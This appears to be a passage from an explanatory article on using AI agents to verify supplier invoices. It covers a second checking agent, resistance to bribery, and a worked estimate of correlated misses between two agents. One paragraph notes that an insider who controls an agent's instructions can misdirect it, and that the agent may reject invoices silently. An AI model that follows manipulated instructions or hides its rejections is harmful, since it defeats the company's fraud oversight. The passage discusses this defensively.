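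The same model can also be a useful second reviewer if it gets a different task. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several reasons why verification can improve results without a change of model. A checker can give its full attention to one claim, look up a source the first attempt left out, recompute a figure, or follow a checklist that people wrote after earlier failures. At the manufacturer, an agent whose only job is to fetch the delivery note and count the pumps might catch an error that it would have made while handling the whole invoice. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most in mathematical and logical tasks, so it may help more with totals and quantities than with deciding whether two descriptions mean the same pump.

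Agents also don't get tired at the end of the quarter. Their accuracy does change with other things, such as the spending limit, but a company can test and control those more easily than a manager's mood.

An agent gains nothing personally from fraud, so nobody can bribe it with a share of $48,000. This is an advantage because half of the known frauds involve an accomplice. However, a dishonest employee who controls the agent's instructions does not need to bribe it. An employee who tries to deceive the agent also runs less risk than one who approaches a colleague, because the agent may reject the invoice without telling anyone. The manufacturer can restore some of that risk by sending every rejection, with the submitter's name, to someone outside the finance department.

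### Testing a pair of agents

None of these studies measured errors on supplier invoices, so the manufacturer needs to measure them itself before deciding how much a second agent's approval adds. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate accuracy and shared mistakes. The company could add known faults to copies of past invoices and run both agents on them separately.

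Suppose two agents check the same 400 faulty invoices. Each misses 20, including 12 that both miss. Both agents therefore miss 3 percent of the invoices, compared with 0.25 percent if their errors were independent, and the correlation between their errors is about 0.58. Of the 20 faulty invoices the first agent missed, the second also missed 12, or 60 percent.

That estimate rests on only 20 errors, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 percent. To narrow the range to about ten percentage points either way, the company would need around 90 misses by the first agent, or about 1,800 faulty invoices at a 5 percent miss rate. Preparing those invoices takes some work, but the agents can process them overnight.
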